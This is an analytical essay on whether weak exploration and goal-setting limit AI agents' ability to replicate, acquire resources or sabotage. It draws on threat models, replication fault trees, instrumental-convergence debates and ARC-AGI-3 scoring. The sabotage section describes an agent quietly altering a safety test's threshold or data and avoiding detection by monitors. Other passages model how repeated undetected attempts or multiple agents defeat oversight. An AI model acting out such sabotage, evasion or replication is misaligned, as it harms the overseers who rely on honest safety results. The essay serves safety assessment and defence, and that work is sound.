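# Does weakness at exploration and goal-setting in unfamiliar environments limit dangerous AI autonomy?

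## What exploration, goal-setting and dangerous autonomy mean

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and observes the result. Companies use agents to write software, search the web and operate computer systems, often for hours with little supervision. AI safety researchers worry that an agent could also do serious harm without anyone directing it, for instance by copying itself to computers that nobody monitors. One argument for a lower estimate of the danger is that an agent would seem unable to do such harm on its own if it cannot find its way around an unfamiliar environment and cannot work out what to aim for there.

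The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions that untrained people can solve. By 2 September, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 99.95% for OpenAI's GPT-6. Anyone who had counted weakness at exploration and goal-setting as a safeguard had to ask whether the weakness was gone, or whether it had ever been a safeguard.

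### Agents, harnesses and novel environments

A language model needs other software to act as an agent. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a model on its own takes in text, outputs text and stops, and keeps no memory between calls. It can request a tool, but other software, called the harness, has to run it. The harness also gives the model its instructions, tools and memory, feeds results back to it and controls when it stops. Some developers use "harness" only for the loop itself and call the instructions and tool descriptions the "scaffold". The broad sense, everything in the agent except the model, is more useful for questions of safety.

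Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model working together. The harness can matter a great deal, as the title of OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) indicates. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance through its harness, settings and prompts. A low score can reflect poor elicitation as easily as a missing skill.

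The harness also affects how much an agent does alone. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines autonomy as the degree to which an agent can decide on and execute actions independently. A harness may contain checkpoints where a person has to approve the next step, and an operator who removes them makes the agent more autonomous without changing the model.

An environment is novel if nobody has told the agent its rules and the agent did not meet them in training. *OPINE-World* (2026), a paper on agents that play unfamiliar games, describes this formally. At step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, of which the agent sees only a rendering, $\omega_t = g(s_t)$. The agent picks an action $a_t$ from a finite list. The environment moves to a new state, $s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$, and returns a reward, $r_t = R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. $T$ is the set of rules for how the environment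 changes, and $R$ is the set of rules for how it gives rewards. In the hardest case the agent does not know $T$, $R$, the goal or what its own actions do, and has to learn all of this from what it sees and the rewards it gets. Exploration means acting to learn these things.

Few real environments leave an agent with this much to discover. Suppose an operator gives an agent an account on the internal network of a company it has never dealt with. The agent does not know which machines exist, what the business uses them for or who reads the logs. It does know how operating systems, passwords and databases behave, because its training data contained many examples of them. In terms of the formulas, the agent is familiar with most of $T$ and the meaning of nearly every action, but it does not know the state of this particular network. In a game built from scratch, it would not have that help. To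 check for novelty, ARC-AGI-3's designers judged two games too alike if a single program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Two ordinary company networks might well fail that check, since so much of what works on one works on the other.

*Look Before You Leap* (2026) treats exploration as a measurable ability to discover tools, rules and affordances (the things an environment lets an agent do). It warns that stronger exploration may indirectly make agents more autonomous. A common measure is action efficiency, which compares how many actions an agent and people need to complete a task. The ARC Prize Foundation chose this measure partly because fewer actions mean less exposure to hazards. For an agent doing something forbidden on a company network, the hazard is detection, and most actions there are logged.

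### Three meanings of "goal-setting"

Writers on agents use "goal-setting" for at least three abilities, and the company network can illustrate all of them.

*Goal inference* is working out an objective that someone else built into a task but did not state. Suppose an operator gives an agent access to an account and the message "please finish this". The agent finds a half-copied customer database, a new and nearly empty server, and a support ticket that mentions Friday. It concludes that the operator wants the database on the new server by Friday. The operator knows the right answer, and the agent may get it wrong.

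*Sub-goal formation* is choosing intermediate aims that serve a goal already given. If the operator did write "move the customer database to the new server by Friday", the agent would need disk space, a password for the new server and an hour when few customers are online, and each of these would become a sub-goal. *AGI isn't just a technology* argues that we should expect AI systems to work this way because explicit sub-goals split a large problem into parts and allow backward-chaining, which means reasoning from the desired end to the step that must come just before it. Even a harmless goal can lead to harmful sub-goals, since an agent without the password could take one from an employee's files instead of asking for it.

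*Originating ends* means adopting a final aim that no person or task supplied. Suppose the database is in place and the job is over, but the agent begins collecting passwords from across the network as an end in itself. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) defines the highest of its three levels of autonomy as AI that can develop its own objectives and runs without responsible human oversight.

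An agent's behavior often doesn't show which of these abilities produced it. Suppose an agent copies itself to a second server. It may have done so because the first server kept crashing during a long job, which is sub-goal formation. It may have misread a vague request for "a backup of everything" as including itself, which is mistaken goal inference. The copying would be a case of originating ends only if it served no goal that came from outside the agent. The copy is equally hard for an administrator to remove in every case, so an agent that never originates its own ends can still do harm while pursuing someone else's.

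ARC Prize has added to the confusion by describing its tests of goal inference in words that suggest agents originate their own ends. The paper on ARC-AGI-3 describes goal-setting as the ability to identify "interesting or desirable future states without explicit instructions", guided in part by the agent's "intrinsic drive", and ARC Prize repeats the description in *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*. But the designers built a way of winning into every game, and the prompt for the official runs states that the model's goal is to win. In September 2026, ARC Prize used a narrower wording in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, saying that agents must identify target states "with only sparse rewards", which fits the games better.

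### The dangerous outcomes

*Autonomous replication* means that an AI system copies itself to new computers and keeps the copies running without human help. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also describes it as creating and maintaining copies, and divides the ability into exfiltration (getting out of the developer's computers) and adaptation. The testing group ARC Evals, now called METR and unconnected with ARC Prize, worked with a similar idea in 2023. An AI system has not replicated in the sense that worries people if its copies stop when the server restarts or when someone's cloud account runs out of money.

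*Resource acquisition* means obtaining money, computing power, accounts or access. Agents do this legitimately when an operator tells them to rent a server. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) counts it as a risk when the resources go beyond the agent's intended scope. On the company network, the employee's password would be such a resource.

*Sabotage* means deliberately damaging or corrupting the work or systems to which an agent has access. For example, an agent might alter a nightly backup so that nobody can restore it, then report that the backup is fine. Corrupting a database by mistake doesn't count. Unlike replication, sabotage begins with access that people have already granted. The agent may have worked in the same systems for weeks, with full documentation, in which case the environment is familiar and the agent has little left to explore.

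A related term, *rogue deployment*, refers to a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, even if they are running on the company's own spare machines.

A person can initiate any of these outcomes. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes people who deliberately release self-replicating agents from agents that replicate on their own initiative, and acknowledges that current systems may lack persistent motivations to replicate. When a person supplies the goal, the agent doesn't need to come up with one, but it still has to explore unfamiliar machines and set sub-goals there.

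### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Current agents are weak at exploration and goal-setting in novel environments.
2. Autonomous replication, resource acquisition and sabotage require exploration and goal-setting in novel environments.
3. Therefore current agents are limited in their ability to bring about these outcomes on their own.

The claim that agents are weak is empirical and goes out of date. It may hold for one model and harness but fail for their successors six months later. The claim that the outcomes require these skills should be much more stable because it concerns the outcomes themselves, though networks and their defences change too.

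*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* calls autonomy a necessary condition for loss of control, and ARC Prize calls goal-setting "a cornerstone of autonomy". Together, these statements imply that loss of control requires goal-setting only if "autonomy" means the same thing in both, and it may not. An agent with a one-line instruction, wide permissions and no approval checkpoints is highly autonomous in the sense that it decides and acts independently, but it has not set itself a final aim.

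"Goal-setting" also has to keep one meaning. If a dangerous outcome requires an agent to originate its own goal, evidence that agents are weak at inferring goals in games does not show that the outcome is unlikely, because these are different abilities. The same mismatch arises when a criminal orders an agent to replicate. The goal is then explicit, so poor goal inference would not stop an agent that forms sub-goals well.

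The argument also assumes, without stating it as a premise, that the tests measure the skill an agent needs in a real network. ARC Prize cautions that its games have deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. A real network could be harder than the games because no designer has made sure that a solution exists, or easier because models already know so much about networks. Because the games and real networks may require different skills, even a near-perfect score in the games does not establish that an agent can replicate.

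### Strict preconditions and limiting factors

The word "limited" in the conclusion is ambiguous. It could refer to a strict precondition, which is a skill without which an outcome cannot happen, or to a limiting factor, which is a skill whose weakness makes an outcome slower, rarer or easier to stop, but not impossible. A developer who shows that a model explores badly has ruled out replication if exploration is a strict precondition, but if it is a limiting factor, the developer has shown only that replication is less likely and still needs to find out by how much.

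The claim that skill at exploration is a strict precondition would be false if even one agent reliably scored badly at exploration but still completed the outcome, without human help, in an environment new to it. Failures support the claim only weakly, even in large numbers, because an agent can fail for many other reasons. Anthropic advises that when a leading model never succeeds in many trials, the usual cause is a broken task, not an incapable agent. Failures would be stronger evidence if elicitation was thorough, if the records showed that the agent failed at exploration, and if agents succeeded only once their exploration had passed some threshold.

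Evidence that poor exploration is a limiting factor would show how much it reduces or delays an agent's success. One could test this by giving an agent a map of the company network and measuring how much more often, or how much sooner, it reaches a forbidden server. A large improvement would indicate that exploration had been holding it back. If the map made no difference, the obstacle would lie elsewhere, perhaps in the agent's hacking skill or the network's defences. Comparing strong and weak explorers is less conclusive, since a model that explores better is usually better at programming and planning too. A counterexample that refutes the strict claim does not refute the weaker claim that poor exploration is a limiting factor, because an agent that succeeds despite exploring poorly may still have needed fifty attempts where a better explorer needed two.

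Whether those extra attempts matter depends on who is watching. Suppose that each attempt to reach the forbidden server succeeds with probability $p$ and that an administrator notices it with probability $q$, independently. If nobody is watching, an agent that keeps trying will almost certainly succeed eventually. At $p = 1\%$, 300 attempts give it a 95% chance of at least one success. If the administrator shuts the agent down as soon as an attempt is noticed, the chance that it succeeds unnoticed is $p(1-q)/(p+q-pq)$. With both probabilities at 1%, this is about one half. For an agent that explores better and succeeds in 10% of its attempts, it is about 90%. Weak exploration provides protection in this example, but only because the administrator reads the logs and can act on them.

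## Which skills the threat models require

A threat model describes who or what would cause a harm, the steps involved and the abilities required. Researchers wrote most threat models for AI agents to decide what to test or guard against, and they seldom list exploration or goal-setting by name. To tell whether a dangerous outcome requires these skills, a reader has to check whether the listed abilities involve them.

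### Replication outside human control

In 2023, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, set out ARC Evals' definition of "autonomous replication and adaptation". An AI system has this capability to the extent that it can do four things on its own:

- earn an income, whether from freelance jobs or from online crime;
- turn that income, or anything else it controls, into extra computing power;
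- set up its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its harness on new machines, and improve itself;
- notice that a strategy isn't working and switch to another.

Training can give a model much of what it needs for the first three abilities. Cloud companies publish instructions for renting a server, and the commands for installing software hardly differ between rented machines. The fourth ability is the closest to exploration, but it demands less. If a hosting company rejects an agent's application for an account and the agent applies to a second company, the agent has recognized a failure and changed its strategy without learning why it was rejected. An agent that explored would try to find out why, perhaps by changing the email address and then the payment card, and would use what it learned when applying to a third company. An agent that had memorized many alternatives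 could manage without exploring until it ran out of them.

None of the four abilities is goal-setting. In the tests accompanying the definition, the harness gave each agent a goal, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and the agent had to work out the steps. When an agent refused on ethical grounds, a human overseer edited its text so the run could continue, because the testers wanted to measure ability rather than willingness. The definition therefore covers an agent released by a criminal as well as one that acts on its own initiative. It leaves out escape from the developer because Kinniment and colleagues wanted a threshold that would still be useful if someone had already leaked or stolen the weights. An agent in that position would not need to get through the developer's internal network.

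*RepliBench*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, covers escape. It uses a modified form of fault tree analysis, an engineering method that starts with an accident and works backwards to the events that would have to combine to cause it. For replication, the tree has four main branches. The agent must obtain its own weights from a controlled environment, deploy itself on new computers, obtain the money or computing power to run copies, and persist, which means keeping its access and evading human control for long periods. The institute divided each branch until the pieces were small enough to test. One task is to sign up for a cloud account, with simulated email and text-message checks. Another is to build a system for controlling a network of machines, to a fixed specification.

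An agent that fails at any one branch of the tree cannot replicate by that route. UK AISI concludes that, "under the model we are considering", AI models that can't perform all the tasks probably can't replicate. However, some circumstances remove whole branches. An agent doesn't need to steal its weights if the developer has published them, and it doesn't need to acquire resources if an accomplice pays for servers. The institute also acknowledges that success on every task doesn't prove that an agent can replicate. An agent might pass each part when a tester sets it up, yet fail to see which part should come next, or rent a server in the second step that makes the fourth impossible. Linking the parts requires sub-goal formation, which a test of separate parts mostly leaves out.

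The case that exploration is necessary is strongest for persistence. When a copy of the agent runs on a rented server, the hosting company might suspend the account, a bank might ask for proof of identity, or a security firm might publish a description of the copy's network traffic. The agent's training can't have covered these reactions in detail, because some are responses to what the copies themselves do.

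Replication does not strictly require exploration. Computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves between machines, have spread across the internet with one or two fixed methods of attack and no ability to learn. The comparison is imperfect because a worm runs on almost any machine, whereas a large language model needs expensive hardware. Defenders also eventually fix the vulnerabilities that a worm uses. The same could happen to an agent with a fixed set of methods, so poor exploration might shorten an outbreak without preventing it.

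Because the abilities in these lists are so broad, testers have reason to measure general competence as well as specific skills. METR (formerly ARC Evals) says its research has historically focused on what agents can do on a computer, from small code edits to fully autonomous AI research. More recently, it has also studied whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether people could detect and contain them.

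### Planning and strategic awareness

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers the larger danger that AI systems could gain enough power to disempower humanity. He restricts his argument to systems with three properties.

The first is *advanced capabilities*. The system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, political strategy or persuasion. It need not excel at all of them, so an excellent hacker that is very bad at unfamiliar games could qualify. The second is *agentic planning*. The system makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of how the world works. The third is *strategic awareness*, which means this model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining power over people and the real world. Such a system could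 answer a question like "what would happen if I had access to more computing power" about as well as a person.

Carlsmith does not assume that the system can keep learning while in use or that it has ongoing objectives. A system may have no aims until someone gives it a task, and then plan agentically. His argument therefore does not require the system to set its own goals, and it requires exploration at most indirectly, as a source of the system's world model.

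Skill at games without instructions is an uncertain guide to strategic awareness. Carlsmith considers AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, an agentic planner that lacks strategic awareness because it models only the Go board. A program could also master a set of unfamiliar games without learning anything about data centers or governments. A language model that had never explored anything could still learn a good deal about both from text.

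Planning can also make up for some exploration. Carlsmith thinks planning is especially valuable in complicated, unfamiliar settings where an agent gets few chances to learn from its mistakes. If an agent can predict from general knowledge that a company keeps its backups on a separate server with its own password, it doesn't have to probe to find this out. Where general knowledge doesn't apply, the agent has to explore or guess.

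Carlsmith warns against being confident that a task requires a particular capability, and his warning applies to the claim that replication or sabotage requires exploration. He judges that people have a poor record of inferring what an AI system needs for a task from how humans do it. For example, AlphaStar plays the strategy game StarCraft well, but in 2022 it was unclear whether it used the high-level planning that one might have expected the game to require. Similarly, a person who joins an unfamiliar company learns its systems by exploring them and asking colleagues, but an agent might do the same job by recalling thousands of similar systems.

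In a later essay, from a series on how to solve the alignment problem, Carlsmith breaks agency into more parts. To seek power in ways nobody intended, an agent has to make plans, act on them, and stick to a plan long enough to carry it out. Its search for plans must also include a "rogue option". As for motivation, the agent must care about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough for extra power to be useful. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to hack into more computers, even if they would help.

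An agent that never thinks of the rogue option might be harmless even if it could easily carry it out. On the company network, it might have read access to the employee's password file and not consider using it. Carlsmith distinguishes two such cases. A person who has never thought of embezzling might reject the idea at once if it came up. A guiltless sociopath might fail to think of robbing an elderly neighbor, though the plan would suit him well. The second case worries Carlsmith more, because safety then depends on a highly intelligent system continuing to make a mistake. A different task or a hint in a document could be enough to make the agent think of the option.

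The failure in the second case is a kind of weakness at sub-goal formation, but game scores would hardly measure it, because the agent is searching through possible plans in its own reasoning, not through an unfamiliar environment. It might map the network efficiently but overlook the password, or the reverse.

Weak exploration could also affect whether an agent chooses a rogue option that it has considered. Carlsmith's example is an employee who could steal $10 million from her company and thinks she has about a 50% chance of getting away with it. She weighs how much she wants the money, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, how bad it would be to get caught, and how content she is with her job. An agent that knows it blunders in unfamiliar networks should estimate a lower chance of success and find the honest option more attractive. But this deterrent depends on the agent judging its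 own ability correctly. An overconfident agent would make the attempt anyway, and its weak exploration would then limit the harm only if it made the attempt fail.

### Instrumental convergence

If an agent has to think of a harmful sub-goal before pursuing it, this takes almost no discovery, according to a long-standing argument. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still behave harmfully, because sufficiently advanced systems will have "drives", or tendencies that are present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 into the thesis of *instrumental convergence*. It holds that some intermediate aims would help to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

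*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) lists the usual examples of instrumental goals, including survival, resources, information, better cognition, keeping one's final goals and keeping one's options open. An agent moving a database, training a model or answering customers' emails could benefit from more disk space and wider permissions. None of them has to infer a hidden objective to see that resources would help. The idea is also familiar to language models, which learn from public text, where people have discussed it for years.

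Information is also on the list of convergent instrumental goals, so an agent with almost any goal has a reason to explore. That doesn't make the agent good at getting information. Instrumental convergence removes much of the difficulty of choosing an aim, but it doesn't help the agent work out how to achieve it.

A small example shows why agents with different goals tend to keep their options open. Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. The first lets it pick outcome A or B, and the second leads only to outcome C. If every ranking of the three outcomes is equally likely, the agent's favorite is behind the first door two times in three. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2021 for environments with states and rewards, like those in the formula for novel environments above. If a shut-down agent stays in one state forever, shutdown is like the second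 door, and most ways of reassigning the rewards among the states favor avoiding shutdown.

Tarsney proves related results for agents with randomly generated preferences that choose among branching sequences of decisions and chance events. He also shows that a general ranking of choices by power can't always predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose, because which choice gives more useful power can depend on what the agent wants. For example, an agent might face four possible outcomes and have two choices. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. If the agent values one outcome at 0 and the rest at 1, its expected value is 1 from the first choice and 5/6 from the second. If it values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, its expected value is 1/3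 from the first and 1/2 from the second.

Tarsney concludes that the thesis contains some truth but may have limited predictive use. It predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It may predict relatively little in a world with many powerful actors, where seeking power is risky and requires sacrifices. Today's agents operate in that kind of world. Small acquisitions, though, can require little sacrifice. Taking over an unused server adds to what an agent can do and closes off very few options, at least until someone notices.

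Critics object mainly to the step from "useful" to "will pursue". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- *Goal realization*: certain things, such as resources, would help agents achieve a wide range of final goals.
- *Goal pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic goal pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

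Thorstad writes that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An agent has several goals, and it may reject an action that serves one of them because the action conflicts with another.

Thorstad similarly argues that the theorems are weak evidence about an agent with the rewards it actually has. They show that most reassignments of an agent's rewards would favor avoiding shutdown, but training doesn't assign values at random. He also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. Counting states would then lead us to predict that most agents go to Dreamland. If that is right, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If it is wrong because agents would see all the states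 in Dreamland as much the same, then counting states isn't a good way to predict behavior.

He has less evidence about real models. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up research. It refused and gave moral reasons. The reply shows that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but not how a model would act in a long task with tools and a deadline.

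Other objections are narrower. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. This would remove goal preservation from the usual list of convergent instrumental goals but leave resource acquisition on it. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and questions whether the existing accounts can support the argument's conclusions about danger.

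These objections bear on how likely agents are to seek power, but they give little support to the idea that weak goal-setting keeps people safe. Thorstad knows that money is useful, but his values keep him from stealing from the bank. If an agent's values similarly keep it from taking over a spare server, a later model with the same values and better exploration might be just as safe. An agent whose values permitted the theft would easily identify it as a goal. Thorstad most directly attacks the catastrophic claim, but an agent could steal a modest amount of computing power even if that claim is false.

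### Sabotage in a familiar codebase

An agent inside a company may not need to acquire resources. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes what could go wrong once agents do most of the research and engineering at an AI company. The paper sets this threshold at the point where giving up the agents would reduce the company's productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers.

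Agents could then sabotage safety work by adding harmful material to the synthetic data used for training, falsifying the results of a safety experiment, or inserting bugs that delay it. An agent evaluating other models might not report their bad behavior. Clymer and colleagues also describe unauthorized internal deployments, in which agents use computing power meant for experiments to do dangerous research. The agents could be acting on their own misaligned goals or on behalf of a person, such as a rogue employee.

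An agent that has spent a month maintaining the code for a safety test can read the whole codebase, its documentation and its change history as part of its job. It can also run the tests as often as it likes without raising suspicion. If it wanted a dangerous model to pass, it might change the threshold in one line or drop a few difficult cases from the data. It would need a good understanding of the code and some skill at making a harmful change look like an ordinary mistake, but it could acquire both through its normal work.

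A copy of a model on the open internet faces many more unfamiliar situations. It needs an account, a way to pay, and a machine large enough to run on, and it may lose any of them without warning. Each new provider has its own checks. The copy also has to keep operating for months, while the sabotage may be complete after a single change.

The saboteur may not know how people check its work. It can't see how carefully a reviewer reads, or whether a second system records its changes. Finding out by experiment is dangerous, because testing the monitoring may trigger an alarm. Exploration is still useful, but for a much smaller part of the environment. The company has some control over how unfamiliar that part is. It can keep details of its monitoring out of the documents that agents read, change the monitoring often, or move agents between projects before they learn who approves what.

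Sabotage doesn't require vastly superhuman ability either. *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems* concerns systems well beyond those available when it was written but below superintelligence. Companies have begun to let outsiders assess their internal agents for such risks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot assessment of rogue deployment risk with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

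### What can take the place of each skill

The table compares five outcomes. The ratings are judgments based on the threat models, not experimental results. "Required" means a skill is a strict precondition for the outcome, and "helpful" means it is a limiting factor. Prior knowledge, human instruction and repeated attempts can each replace a skill in some cases. The table leaves out programming and hacking ability, which most of the outcomes also require.

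| Outcome | Exploration | Choosing the final aim | Sub-goal formation | Changing strategy after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining one resource, such as a rented server | Helpful; prior knowledge of common services can replace most of it | Replaceable by human instruction or by an ordinary task that the resource would serve | Helpful; step-by-step instructions can replace it | Helpful; many attempts can replace it if failures are cheap |
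| Copying a model to one new machine | Helpful; prior knowledge or many attempts can replace it | Replaceable by human instruction or by an ordinary task | Helpful; instructions or a ready-made script can replace it | Helpful; many attempts can replace it |
| Keeping copies running for months on the open internet | Helpful at first; required if defenders keep blocking known methods | Replaceable by human instruction, given once at the start | Required, unless a person does the planning | Required under ARC Evals' definition |
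| Rogue deployment inside a company | Helpful; existing access and documentation can replace much of it | Replaceable by human instruction or by an ordinary task | Required, unless a person does the planning | Helpful; attempts are risky if the company monitors its computers |
| Sabotage in a familiar codebase | Helpful for learning what reviewers check; prior knowledge can replace the rest | Replaceable by human instruction | Helpful; instructions can replace it | Helpful, but a failed attempt may expose the agent |

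In most rows, an ordinary task can give an agent the aim even if no one instructs it to do harm, because servers, copies of itself and extra computing power are useful for so many tasks. Sabotage fits this pattern less well. An agent might disable a safety check because it slows down a job, but deliberately corrupting safety research seems to need a motive that the job doesn't provide.

Prior knowledge becomes a weaker substitute for exploration and goal-setting the longer an outcome has to last. It may be enough to rent the first server, but not to deal with a security team that has studied the agent's previous twenty servers. People can also help by advising the agent when it gets stuck, but an outcome that needs constant human advice is no longer autonomous.

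### When repeated attempts replace efficient exploration

Repeated attempts are the substitute whose value depends most on the defenders. UK AISI reports its results partly as "pass@10", the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in ten tries. If the tries are independent, an agent that reaches 50% on this measure succeeds in only about 6.7% of single attempts. Failed tries have no consequences for the agent in a test, but on a real network any of them might alert someone.

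Let $p$ be the probability that an attempt succeeds and $d$ the probability that the defenders detect a failed attempt. Here a success counts whether or not anyone notices it, as it might if an agent copied a model's weights to a machine beyond the company's reach. In the earlier example of the forbidden server, a success counted only if the administrator failed to notice it.

Each attempt can end in one of three ways:

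- it succeeds, with probability $p$;
- it fails and the defenders detect it, with probability $d(1-p)$, which ends the run;
- it fails unnoticed, with probability $(1-p)(1-d)$, and the agent tries again.

Let $S$ be the probability that the agent succeeds before the defenders detect it. After an unnoticed failure the agent is back where it started, so its chance from then on is again $S$. Therefore

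$$S = p + (1-p)(1-d)S.$$

Solving for $S$ gives

$$S = \frac{p}{p+d(1-p)}.$$

Three cases show how the two probabilities interact.

| Success per attempt, $p$ | Detection per failure, $d$ | Success before detection, $S$ | Average number of attempts before the run ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 17% | 17 |
| 20% | 5% | 83% | 4 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 91% | 91 |

If defenders catch 5% of failures, the efficient agent is about five times as likely to succeed as the inefficient one. If they catch only 0.1%, the inefficient agent is more likely to succeed than the efficient agent was at 5%. The inefficient agent would match the efficient agent's 83% chance of success if defenders caught about 0.2% of its failures.

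When $p$ is small, the odds of success before detection are roughly $p$ to $d$. Repeated attempts can therefore replace efficient exploration when each failure is much less likely to be detected than each attempt is to succeed. To limit the 1% agent to a 10% overall chance of success, a company would need to detect about 9% of its failures. An agent's exploration score gives at most a rough estimate of $p$, while $d$ depends on the company's monitoring.

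The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that neither probability changes. It also assumes that the agent learns nothing from failure, that it can keep trying indefinitely, and that detection ends the run immediately. Any of these assumptions can be wrong, which can shift the result in either direction.

Attempts are often not independent. Repetition can make up for bad luck, but not for a lack of knowledge that every attempt requires. Suppose an agent knows only one way to break in, which works on 1% of networks and never on the rest. Its first attempt on a randomly chosen network has a 1% chance of succeeding, but if that fails, repeating it on the same network is useless. The agent would have to try other networks or learn a second method.

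If the agent does learn, its chances improve quickly. Suppose its first attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure adds one percentage point to the next. With detection at 5%, its overall chance rises from 17% to about 59%. Learning from failed attempts is a form of exploration, so a poor explorer would miss part of this gain. Defenders may learn as well. If an unexplained failure leads them to change passwords or watch the logs more closely, $p$ falls or $d$ rises, and later attempts are worth less than the first.

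A limit on time or money favors efficient agents. With only 20 attempts, the agent with $p=1\%$ and $d=0.1\%$ has about an 18% chance of success instead of 91%. The agent with $p=20\%$ and $d=5\%$ stays at 83% because it rarely needs that many attempts.

Detection may also fail to end the danger. If reviewers read the logs once a day and the agent can make 100 attempts before they do, it has a 63% chance of succeeding in that time even at $p=1\%$. Running several agents also raises the chance of success. If catching one doesn't lead the defenders to the others, ten separate agents, each with a 17% chance, have an 84% chance of at least one success.

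Finally, a serious outcome usually requires more than one success. Suppose that replication has four consecutive stages, like the branches of the fault tree, and that detection at any stage ends the run. An agent with an 83% chance of success at each stage completes all four about 48% of the time, while an agent with a 17% chance does so less than once in a thousand runs. Weak exploration therefore protects much more against a long chain of unfamiliar, well-monitored steps than against a single change to code the agent already knows.

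## Experiments with games that have no instructions

Games built from scratch test how well an agent explores when its training gives it little help. ARC Prize released a set of such games, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. Its two predecessors were sets of puzzles in which the solver infers from a few examples the rule that links one colored grid to another. Those puzzles supply all the information at the start, but in ARC-AGI-3 an agent gets information only by acting, and its score falls as it uses more actions.

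### How the games work

The benchmark contains 135 games, which its designers call environments. Each is a series of levels on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, in up to 16 colors. A player has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo, and a click on a chosen cell. Nothing changes between turns, so a player can think for as long as it likes. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the shapes represent or what counts as winning.

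Suppose pressing a key moves a square one step to the right, and pressing it again does nothing. The square may have hit a wall, or the key may work only once, or only near certain objects. The agent has to choose its next action partly to find out which.

The designers tried to make prior knowledge useless beyond a few basics that nearly everyone has: objects persist and can collide, shapes have insides and outsides, things fall and bounce, and some objects pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers, recognizable pictures or conventions such as green for "go". Their names are four-character codes, so the names don't reveal the goal.

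The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. To rule out winning by luck, the designers ran up to a million random actions on each game. They aimed for levels that random play solves less than once in 10,000 tries, but allowed exceptions for tutorials. In ls20, for instance, random play wins the first level once in 355 tries.

Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models, and keeps the last 55 for its competition. Hiding games makes it less likely that models have trained on them. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 on the older puzzles, the model's reasoning used the correct code for turning numbers into colors, although nobody had given it the code. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as strong evidence that the puzzles were well represented in the model's training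 data. The hidden games are also harder than the public ones and deliberately use different mechanics, so scores on hidden and public games are not comparable.

ARC Prize tested the games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, usually for less than ten minutes, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level. The statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule, but OpenAI estimated from the recorded human games that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public set.

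### How actions become a score

For each level, the designers rank the people who completed it by how many actions they used. The baseline $h$ is the count for the person in the middle, or for the slower of the middle two. If the agent completes the level in $a$ actions, its score for that level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

The square makes inefficiency expensive. If people need 10 actions and the agent needs 100, the ratio is 0.1 and the agent earns 1%. If it needs 20 actions, it earns 25%. The cap of 1.15 stops an agent that finds a two-action shortcut from making up for poor play elsewhere. (As printed, the formula squares the cap too and so allows about 132% for a level, whereas the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%.)

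Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. If a game has $n$ levels and the agent completes the first $k$, its score for the game is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{1+2+\dots+k}{1+2+\dots+n},\ \frac{1\cdot S_1+2\cdot S_2+\dots+n\cdot S_n}{1+2+\dots+n}\right),$$

where an uncompleted level scores zero. The first term prevents an agent from earning more than the share of the game it completed, however fast it was. The total is the average over all the games.

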